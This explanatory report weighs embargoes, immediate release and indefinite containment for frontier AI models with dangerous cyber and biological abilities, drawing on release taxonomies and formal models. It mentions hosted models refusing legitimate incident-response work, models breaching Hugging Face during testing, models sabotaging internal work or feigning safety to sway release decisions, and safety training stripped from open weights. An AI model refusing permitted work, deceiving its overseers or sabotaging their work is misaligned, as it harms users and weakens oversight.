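# Time-limited embargoes on dangerous frontier AI models, and the vetting done before public release

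## What an embargo on an AI model is

An embargo on an AI model is a period during which the developer keeps a finished model from the general public. The period has a stated end, which may be a date or a condition. Selected organisations, called early users, may work with the model in the meantime. A developer whose model can break into computer systems, or help someone make a biological weapon, may choose an embargo instead of releasing the model to everyone at once or withholding it with no plan to release it.

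Models with the first of these abilities already exist. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that, given the right tools and access, its model Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For biology, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the worrying ability as significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

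An embargo differs from indefinite containment in having a stated end. A model is under indefinite containment when its developer keeps it from the public without naming a date or condition for release, even if some outside customers can use it. In November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find software vulnerabilities and test how attackers could exploit them. It gave access to only a few customers, after verifying their identities. CNA's article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported a timetable for extending access to other approved customers of the same security programme, but none for the public. According to that report, then, GPT-6 Cyber is under indefinite containment.

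Some cases are harder to classify. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Meeting those standards is a condition for release, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and an outsider could not tell from the condition whether the wait will last three weeks or a year.

A defender-first window is an embargo during which selected defenders, such as the makers of browsers and operating systems, use the model to repair weaknesses before attackers can use it to find them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave chosen partners this kind of early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

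Embargoes also differ in the kind of release that follows. In a general release, any paying or registered user can reach the model through the developer's service, and the model stays on the developer's servers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) for anyone to download. The developer can withdraw or restrict a general release within hours, but it cannot recall an open-weight release.

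### From closed models to downloadable weights

Researchers were debating how to release AI models well before any developer had one like Astra. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an approach in which the developer lets people use a system without giving them a copy. The developer must control how people use the system and prevent them from altering or reverse-engineering it to get around the restrictions. Keeping the model on its own servers lets the developer do both. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), summarizing Shevlane's idea, notes that the developer can also monitor users and revoke their access.

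*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options for releasing a model into six levels, from a model that nobody outside the company has seen to one that anybody can copy in full.

| Level | What people outside the developer get |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not even know that the model exists |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps over a period set beforehand |
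| Hosted | Use of the model through the developer's website or app, mostly typing something in and reading what comes out |
| Cloud or API (an interface through which other programs call the model) | More room for research and sometimes for further training, with the developer still able to track users and limit their rate of use |
| Downloadable | The weights, though the developer may withhold other parts such as the training data |
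| Fully open | Everything, including training data and code |

Staged release describes a change over time, while the other five levels in this list describe what outsiders receive. Solaiman's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019. She says the waiting time allows for work that lowers the risk, such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. She treats the choice of recipients as a separate question, which she calls gating. A developer can limit hosted access, an API or even a download to a chosen group.

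In Solaiman's terms, an embargo keeps a model fully closed, or open only to a gated group, until a stated end. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, likewise lists the breadth of recipients and the length of the embargo as separate decisions. Separating them is useful because a developer can get one right and the other wrong. An embargo achieves little if fifty well-chosen early users have only a week, or if it lasts a year but the early users don't include the people who maintain the vulnerable software.

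Gating works much better when the developer hosts the model than when users download the weights. Solaiman points out that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their login details or pass the weights on. She calls gated downloads an unreliable technical barrier, though still of some use as an obstacle. As a warning, she cites the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, offered hosted access before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days into the hosted phase. A leak can also end an embargo before the date the developer has announced.

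The phrase "open source" causes some confusion because people generally use it for both of the last two levels, ungated downloads and fully open models (Seger et al., 2023). *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the paper that makes this observation, rejects the idea that a developer's only options are open and closed. It recommends staged and gated access over unrestricted release for the most capable models.

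### What an embargo leaves running

An embargo restricts public access to a model, but the developer can still train it further, test it, build the next one, and have its own staff work with it. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An embargo delays external deployment, or limits it to a few organisations, without restricting the first two stages.

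Those two stages carry risks of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, during testing. Keeping a model from the public doesn't prevent such accidents, because they start inside the developer's own systems. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. Unlike an embargo, its response restricted internal work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and required monitoring whenever anyone ran the still unreleased Astra with tools. It put the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored work.

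In its policy, Anthropic raises the related worry that models with wide access to sensitive systems might sabotage the work around them. In the near term, it expects this risk to apply most to models used heavily within AI companies, where they could influence how developers train later models and judge their safety. Anthropic also notes that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than the public product.

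Anthropic's announcements at the end of November 2026 covered both public release and the company's internal work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, from Scripps News, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and set a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Only the pause on general release concerns the public, and an outsider can call it an embargo only if Anthropic says what would end it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then asked for laws that would also cover developers' internal work. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he proposed that companies assess the risks before they begin training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or deploy it internally,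 and that regulators be able to block either step.

### One ability, two uses

The case for giving some people early access rests on the fact that attackers and defenders need the same skill, finding flaws in software. A working exploit shows a maintainer that a flaw is real and needs fixing, but a criminal can use it to break in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the new capabilities as both strengthening defences and enabling attacks. CNA reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

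*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest between attackers and defenders as a race. Both must first detect the flaw. The attacker then has to write an exploit and use it, while the defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Once the patch is out, attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. If both sides receive a better model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps, and no model makes users install updates faster. A defender-first window is meant to offset this advantage by leaving attackers with the previous generation of models for a while.

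Landolt and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the defender's route is longer, though this matches how software companies work. They also write only about software. A model that helps someone make a pathogen offers defenders nothing as direct as a patch, so the argument for giving defenders access first needs further work before it applies to biology.

Landolt and colleagues use the word "embargo" differently from this report. In their model, the developer chooses a window, *W*, counted in rounds of one week. *W* = 0 is a public release. Any *W* from 1 up to the horizon, which they set at 48 rounds, is a "pre-release", in which defenders get the AI model immediately and attackers get it *W* rounds later, when it becomes public. They reserve "embargo" for withholding the AI model from both sides over the whole horizon, so their claim that an embargo gives defenders no advantage refers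 to an AI model that nobody outside the company can use. This report counts both arrangements as embargoes, provided they have an end. Their pre-release is a defender-first window, and their embargo, which never ends within the period they study, is closest to indefinite containment.

### Safeguards and capability thresholds

Developers can also release a dangerous model with safeguards, which are measures to stop it from helping with harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They also monitor accounts and check who is behind them. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways round the defences.

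The exemptions exist because of dual use. A classifier strict enough to stop an attacker will also hinder legitimate work on the same subject, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore lists refusals of legitimate incident-response work among the things a provider should measure. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme addresses this by verifying identities and giving stronger cyber abilities to the defenders who pass. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) presents it as a middle position between a public model and one limited to a closed circle of users. Such an arrangement can run for years without an embargo.

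Safeguards of this sort depend on the developer hosting the model. Solaiman notes that users can more easily weaken or disable a model's safety controls once they download it, so a developer that judges a model safe for general release has not necessarily judged its weights safe to publish.

Most large developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs safeguards. These thresholds are written descriptions of what a model would have to be able to do to pose a severe risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety policies as of December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and all twelve described measures to limit misuse after deployment.

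OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it can, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical for cybersecurity. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes how OpenAI reviews a model before deployment. One document records whether the model has crossed a threshold, and another records how well the safeguards work. A group of senior staff reads both and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

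Anthropic's first policy was similar. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

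A rule of this type can produce an unplanned embargo, since a model that crosses the threshold has to wait until its safeguards are ready. But the length of the wait depends only on the model. It does not depend on whether browser makers and hospitals have fixed their software in the meantime, which matters most for a defender-first window. Landolt and colleagues make the same criticism of the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they say determine whether to deploy a model but not when.

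The frameworks have also said little about who should receive access. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found decisions about access ad hoc and opaque, and pointed out that OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for choosing them. They wanted companies to test what a model can do under each form of access, assess the risks that different groups of users pose, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access. Where the evidence was unclear, they suggested a sustained period of testing through a secure, closely monitored API, which is close to an embargo with early users.

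The criticism has lost some of its force because developers have since built programmes for verified users, but in at least one reported case access was still far from being decided by criteria published in advance. A US executive order had asked certain companies to submit new models voluntarily for government review. When OpenAI then limited the first rollout of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, its chief executive told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

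## Choosing between immediate release, an embargo and indefinite containment

A developer whose finished model could do serious damage can release it at once, embargo it, or contain it indefinitely. Each choice depends on assumptions about what attackers and defenders will do, some of which can be checked before the decision.

Immediate release makes sense if serious attackers will soon get the same ability from another source, because holding the model back would then mostly deprive people who would have used it well. The case for release also depends on safeguards that keep the model from equipping too many new attackers who could never have built or stolen one themselves.

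Supporters of an embargo accept that the model's dangerous ability will spread, but they expect this to take months or years and expect people to use that time to reduce the damage. Indefinite containment requires stronger assumptions, namely that the harm from release would be severe and irreversible, that defences would take so long that nobody could say when they would be ready, and that withholding this one model would keep the ability from attackers.

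### How long an ability stays rare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, doubts that containment can work for longer than a couple of years. In her 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes between building the most capable models of the day and reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. The most capable models cost more and more to train, so few companies can make them. But once someone has reached a given ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly.

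*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3 to show how a fixed level of ability becomes cheaper and more widely available. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained an estimated 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule aimed at a fixed ability might cover three companies at first, but it would soon have to cover many small developers and eventually, perhaps, individual people.

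Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. If the uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, the amount needed isn't shrinking like this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, but have still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Advanced chips are a comparable bottleneck for training the largest models, but they offer much less control over an ability that may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

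Closed models already have only a short lead. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch measures general capability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

### Using the time to prepare

Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in AI models and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models available, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and treatments that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective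 equipment, and improving disease detection. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field.

Much of this work doesn't require access to the new model. To explain why, Bernardi and colleagues trace the path from an AI system to harm. Someone develops an ability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it harmfully, the first harm occurs, and further damage follows. Staged release acts on the spread, while adaptation assumes the ability will spread and acts on the later steps. In their example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train its staff to recognise the emails, or limit the damage after someone has stolen a document. Their measures for attacks on infrastructure include spare capacity and rapid repair plans.

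By this reasoning, an embargo reduces lasting harm only if someone does the preparatory work. A developer can keep a model from the public for a year, but if hospitals and power companies change nothing, they will face the same attack a year later. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and industry leaders put resources into restricting access while underfunding the work that would help society withstand attacks. If that is right, the weak point of recent embargoes is the lack of money for preparation.

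The buffer and the embargo also cover different periods. Toner would start preparing as soon as people can forecast a specific ability, and she counts better forecasting as one way to lengthen the buffer. OpenAI had already reported, in the safety documentation for its Deep Research tool, that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had begun. The buffer ends when attackers can get the ability from any source, so one developer may end it for everyone by publishing its weights. Extending an embargo past that point does little against attackers who already have a substitute.

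Toner supports modest delays for this reason, including the current practice of keeping the newest models closed, with open equivalents arriving months or years later. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Mythos. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Project Glasswing's stated aim was to let defenders get ahead before less responsible developers gained equivalent abilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, also seems to favour staggered release for models like Mythos, according to Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*.

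Toner does not claim that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and infrastructure companies could be very slow to change. She is pessimistic about how things would go if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because society has little experience adapting to that kind of danger.

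### When a release cannot be undone

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain propose lasting limits on who can use the most capable models. They sort AI systems into three tiers, which regulators or a standards body would assign:

- Tier 1 is for learning. Its models have deliberately limited abilities, and developers can publish the weights.
- Tier 2 is for research and development. Users register and identify themselves, and the controls tighten as the models become more capable.
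- Tier 3 is for frontier models. Only vetted organisations get access, the provider logs what they do, and nobody outside can download the weights.

Regulators would assess a system on four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The system would be placed in the highest tier it reaches on any measure, so a company could not put a powerful autonomous model in Tier 1 by selling it to schools.

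Toh and Jain express the same idea with an upper limit, *B*, on how widely a developer may offer a system. *B* runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). It never rises as capability, autonomy or potential consequences grow, and never falls as the evidence of safety improves. At the highest capability that anyone should build, *B* is 0.

Their main evidence concerns open-weight models. Researchers removed the safety training from one, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. Another group did something similar to other models with about a hundred training examples. A developer's safety tests therefore reveal little about the altered copies that others will make, and the developer cannot update or withdraw those copies. People have also removed safety training from a closed model by using the developer's service for customising it, but there the developer can notice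 the attack and cut off the account.

This evidence supports keeping dangerous weights private. It is much weaker support for Tier 3's restriction of hosted access to vetted organisations, because the developer keeps control of a hosted model even after a general release. Justifying that restriction requires an argument that the harm itself is irreversible. For example, a company can switch off a model that helped someone make a contagious pathogen, but that would not stop the outbreak.

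The limit *B* also has no term for time. A model in Tier 3 stays there even as software companies repair their products and rivals publish equivalents, unless a regulator reassesses it. A proposal usable for embargoes would need a rule for moving a model down a tier, perhaps when a defence is in place or a substitute is widely available.

Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights will leak, that some developers will publish regardless of the rules, and that limiting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They hope to make uncontrolled copies rarer and more expensive. Their proposal also depends on institutions to assign the tiers and decide who gets access. Konwinski (2026) objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that leading developers, however well-intentioned, assume such decisions are theirs to make. Giving the decision to a regulator answers part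 of this objection, but access to the most capable models would still be limited to fewer people.

### The gap between internal and public models

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post from AI Futures Notes, discusses what the developer does with the model while the public waits. Its author mainly worries that an AI system with goals no human shares will take power, or that a few people will use an AI system to take power for themselves.

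The argument begins with a company that uses a new model in its own AI research to help build a more capable successor, then uses the successor in the same way. The goals of a later system that could seize power would therefore depend on models that employees had been using long before. Testing that system just before its public release might come too late, because it could pretend to be safe or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competition would add to the pressure to release it.

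A growing gap between a company's internal and public models leaves people outside the company with less understanding of what AI can do and less time to respond. It also deprives them of tools that help with safety research, public reasoning and cooperation. The author therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows its development and internal use of AI. The author would even have companies publicly release models that can almost automate AI research before using them internally for that research.

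The same delay could matter more as progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay about outside researchers' access, uses a forecast in which AI makes a company's employees 2.8 times as fast at software research in June 2028 and 84 times as fast in February 2029. Outsiders whose models are three months behind would work perhaps 2 times as fast in June 2028 and 9 times as fast in February 2029. With a six-month lag, they would work only 3.3 times as fast in February 2029. These numbers depend on a forecast of extremely rapid progress, and the author expects them to overstate the gap for work other than software research.

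One remedy is to give independent safety researchers, auditors and developers of defensive tools the same models that employees use, which an embargo with well-chosen early users can do. AI Futures Notes concedes that select access would bring some of the benefits of wide use, but guesses that it would miss most of them, because wide use reveals more about a model's abilities and makes more people aware of them. Publishing information can at least help with awareness. Anthropic released a 244-page description of Mythos when it announced that the public would not get the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) asks developers to disclose dangerous capabilities and their policies for handling internal risks. It also calls for much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

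The post concedes that delaying the first models that carry a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, since public use helps people understand the risks and lets more defenders prepare. In the long term, the post says, delay is likely, though not certain, to be harmful. The post also describes a strategy in which developers always keep public models well behind the frontier, so that defenders retain a large advantage. This might be the best protection against misuse for some years, but it would be expensive, and a sudden jump in public capability could catch society unprepared.

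The post gives two other reasons to delay public release. Public access lets rivals use a model for their own AI research or train on its answers, which speeds up the whole field. The author thinks this is plausibly the biggest downside of release. Delaying public release could also be a first step towards delaying internal use. One reader commented that the post really implies slowing development and internal deployment, as its subtitle already suggests.

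That reply seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. The post argues against embargoes that leave a company free to build successors as fast as before. Its argument applies less strongly to Anthropic's measures of November 2026, which slowed internal work and paused general release. The argument also depends on AI doing much of the work of building the next AI. For a model that is good at finding software flaws but contributes little to AI research, the near-term risk of misuse deserves more weight.

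### Comparing four policies in one calculation

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* is an attempt to weigh delay, misuse and wider benefits together. Its starting point is a developer that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. Commey compares four policies:

- Controlled access: selected users work with the model through a hosted or otherwise restricted service, with no planned public release.
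- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model early, and the developer later publishes the weights with safeguards.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes the weights at once with few restrictions.

Of the four options Commey compares, controlled access corresponds to indefinite containment, the defender-first window is an embargo, and the other two are forms of immediate release. The comparison has no separate option for general release. Controlled access comes closest, but Commey assumes that it reaches far fewer defenders than open weights do (0.18 against 1.00 on his scale).

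Commey divides attackers into two groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute while the developer restricts the model. They might steal the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers mostly have to wait for an easy public release. Defenders also look for substitutes, and Commey's first three propositions depend on who finds one faster.

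#### Whom a restriction delays

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per year of finding an adequate substitute. This rate is *a* for sophisticated attackers and *d* for defenders, and *r* is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. Under restriction, the discounted time that attackers spend with the ability is *a* / (*r*(*a* + *r*)). For defenders, it is *d* / (*r*(*d* + *r*)).

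It follows that restriction gives sophisticated attackers more discounted access than defenders exactly when *a* is greater than *d* (Proposition 1). Commey's baseline has *a* = 0.95, *d* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.35, so under restriction attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. With these values, the formula gives 2.09 discounted years of access for attackers and 1.90 for defenders.

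Proposition 2 gives the expected ability that immediate release would add by a chosen date. For attackers, this is the model's usefulness to them multiplied by *e*^(−*at*), the chance that they still lack a substitute after *t* years of restriction. At the baseline rates, with usefulness set to 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders after one year. But an opportunistic attacker with almost no chance of finding a substitute gains nearly 1.

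Release can also help attackers more than defenders. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much ability for attackers as for defenders. Even when attackers find substitutes faster, they can gain more from release if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

#### When release overtakes control

In Proposition 3, Commey compares broad release with controlled access, assuming for simplicity that harm grows in proportion to attackers' ability. As *a* rises, controlled access prevents less harm and broad release compares more favourably. The better option switches from controlled access to broad release at *a*\* = *r* × *θ* / (1 − *θ*), if it switches at all.

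*θ* is how much worse release would be than control if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm those attackers would do if they had the ability from the start. If *θ* is 0.75 and *r* is 0.35, the switching point is 1.05, which corresponds to an average wait of about 11 months. Under these assumptions, release is better if attackers would find a substitute sooner than that on average.

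A switching point doesn't always exist. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss is severe enough, control remains better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Release can be better even when those attackers find substitutes slowly, provided open access is valuable enough.

#### The baseline and the 2,048 settings

Commey then uses a fuller calculation in which harm rises disproportionately as the gap between attackers and defenders grows. It also accounts for the window, and he searches for the best length between zero and two years. The welfare scores below are in arbitrary units, and only the differences between them have meaning. The last column gives the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions under which each policy scored highest.

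| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of combinations won |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defender-first window | -1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | -1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | -1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | -1.955 | 6.8% |

The window narrowly scores best at the baseline. It lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped it at two and warns against treating the result as a recommended length. The baseline assumptions are illustrative. For example, he supposes that the window reaches nearly half as many defenders as open weights do, and that publishing weights carries a one-time loss because nobody can recall them. An embargo with twelve early users and no open-weight release at the end could score quite differently.

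The shares in the last column are not probabilities either, so the 43.6% for safeguarded open weights does not mean that this policy has a 43.6% chance of being right for an actual model. Commey spread the 2,048 combinations evenly over ranges he had chosen for thirteen inputs, such as how fast attackers find substitutes and how much safeguards deter misuse. He had no evidence that each combination was equally likely. The shares also change with the ranges, and controlled access wins 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. He kept several other inputs fixed, including the discount rate.

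The changes in the shares are more informative than their size. Controlled access ranks first in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the highest. The share for safeguarded open weights rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as wider participation in defence becomes more productive. The window leads by less than 0.01 in 118 of the 642 combinations where it ranks first, so a delay makes almost no difference to the total in those cases.

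Commey also distinguishes the policy that is best for society from the one a developer would prefer. A developer's income is a poor guide to how long the public should wait. Restricting a model can protect subscription income and keep customers dependent, even when it has no security value, but a developer that hopes to sell widely loses money by waiting. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that companies recover much of a frontier model's training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up.

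### Conditions for cyber risk

Immediate release of a model that finds and exploits software flaws is most attractive when serious attackers already have an adequate substitute and many defenders do not. Restricting the model then limits defensive work without depriving those attackers of the ability. In Commey's calculation for this case, releasing the weights with safeguards is better than control if the yearly gain from defence and other benefits, minus the harm from added opportunistic misuse, exceeds the discount rate times the one-time loss from irreversible release. A general release without the weights should have a smaller one-time loss, because the developer can withdraw the model.

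Safeguards on AI models can obstruct defenders, as they did after the Hugging Face breach. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, the company's team first tried commercial hosted models, but they refused requests that contained real attack commands and code. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. A single incident with no matched comparison cannot establish how often this happens, but it suggests that a developer planning a general release needs some way for genuine incident responders to get past the refusals.

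An embargo is the better choice when attackers don't yet have a substitute for the model and the defenders given early access can install repairs before attackers get one. Those defenders also need to cover enough of the software at risk, including small open-source projects.

The case for containing a model because of cyber risk is strongest when public access would equip many low-skilled attackers, substitutes would be slow to appear, and wider access would add little to defence. Closed models have only a short lead over open ones, so slow substitution is hard to count on. A developer may be able to limit containment to a specialised cyber version, or to access without the usual refusals, and offer the public a version that blocks the most dangerous work.

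### Conditions for biological risk

Biological defence has no close equivalent of a software patch. The measures on Toner's list, such as vaccines, equipment and disease monitoring, require production, money and public institutions. A government might start requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders well before researchers have a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, but most of these defences are still unlikely to be completed during a fixed embargo of a few months.

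According to AI Futures Notes, biology probably favours attackers more than cyber does, but developers can block dangerous biological requests with less harm to defenders. A general release is therefore possible if outside testers find that the safeguards reliably stop these requests, even when users try to get round them. However, Bernardi and colleagues note that removing or blocking knowledge of viruses could hinder students and scientists who study disease.

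An embargo suits a biological risk when the developer can name something specific that will make release safer, such as a classifier passing its tests or DNA screening beginning. It is better to end the embargo when that condition is met than on a fixed date, because the danger would be unchanged if a vaccine were late or a safeguard failed its test. Giving early users access to the model matters less than it does for cyber risk, because much of the preparation can go ahead without the model.

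Indefinite containment is easiest to defend for open weights that could substantially help someone cause a pandemic, and for hosted versions of such models without biological safeguards. A single successful misuse could do enormous damage that withdrawing the model later would not reverse. But Toner's point about falling costs applies to biology too. Even if a developer contains its own model for years, governments would still need to build defences before someone else publishes an equivalent.

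## Setting the length of the embargo

An embargo that gives defenders early access to a model reduces harm only if they finish repairing vulnerable software before attackers obtain a substitute and before the developer releases the model. The developer controls only the release date. Attackers' progress depends largely on rival developers, thieves and publishers of open weights, and the speed of repair depends on the companies that maintain and use the software. An embargo can therefore be too short for defenders to finish, or continue after attackers have caught up.

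### The chance of finishing first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* contains a formula for this race, which Commey calls Proposition 5. It has three inputs:

- *m* is the rate at which early users put a protection in place. If this takes them six months on average, *m* is 2 per year.
- *s* is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, also per year. It is the same quantity as *a* in Commey's first three propositions.
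- *T* is the length of the embargo in years.

As in his earlier propositions, Commey assumes constant rates, so early users who have not finished a repair are as likely to finish it on any later day as on the first. The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval around time *t* is *m* × e^(−*mt*) times the length of the interval. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−*st*).

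He also assumes that the two sides progress independently. Multiplying the two expressions therefore gives the chance that defenders finish around time *t* and attackers have not yet caught up. Integrating the product from 0 to *T* gives the chance, *P*, that defenders finish in time:

*P* = *m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*T*))

The fraction *m* / (*m* + *s*) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the embargo never ended. The term in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the embargo ends. A longer embargo raises only the bracketed term, so *P* cannot exceed *m* / (*m* + *s*).

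The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast of any actual embargo. Landolt and colleagues use an average repair time of about 63 days for the software sector, taken from a report by the security company Edgescan, so *m* = 365 / 63 = 5.79. For attackers, the example uses the average four-month lag between open-weight and closed models reported in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), so *s* = 12 / 4 = 3. The last column halves only the repair time.

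| Length of the embargo | Chance with 63-day repairs | Chance with repairs twice as fast |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 34% | 55% |
| 90 days | 58% | 77% |
| 168 days | 65% | 79% |
| No end | 66% | 79% |

Thirty days matches the US government's review window, 90 days is the usual deadline for disclosing software vulnerabilities, and 168 days comes from Landolt and colleagues' model. With 63-day repairs, extending the embargo from 30 to 90 days raises the success rate by 24 percentage points, but extending it from 90 to 168 adds fewer than 7. Faster repair makes more difference, since a 90-day embargo with the faster repairs succeeds more often than an endless one with the slower repairs.

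In a more extreme example from Commey, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year embargo then succeeds about 11% of the time, and removing the end date barely raises that rate. Biological defences that take years to develop and produce may be closer to this case than to a browser update.

He also proves that if a head start is the only benefit of waiting, and waiting always has some drawback, the best embargo length shrinks towards zero as attackers get faster. His fuller calculation includes other effects, such as postponing the irreversible loss from publishing weights, so the best length need not shrink. In some cases with very fast attackers, it is either a few days or close to his two-year limit. Both beat immediate release by so little that the calculation offers almost no guidance on length.

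The percentages describe one representative repair, so a result of 58% does not mean that 58% of computers will be safe. Commey also leaves out faulty repairs and leaks by early users, both of which would lower the chance of success.

Assuming constant rates makes short embargoes look better than they probably are. Writing, testing and installing a patch takes time, so few organisations will finish in the first days. If every repair took exactly 63 days, a 30-day embargo would achieve nothing, while any embargo longer than 63 days would succeed about 60% of the time. Attackers and defenders are also not fully independent, because attackers can study a patch to learn about the flaw it fixes.

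### A week-by-week model of patching and attack

Landolt and colleagues model these steps separately. The developer moves first, and its choice of window determines which generation of AI model each side can use each week.

The defender and attacker then compete over one or more software flaws, and each can take one action a week on one flaw. The defender needs four successful steps to ship a patch. The attacker needs two to have an exploit ready, or one if it works backwards from a shipped patch. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds. Every other action has a chance of success that depends on the AI model in use, and a side that fails can try again the next week.

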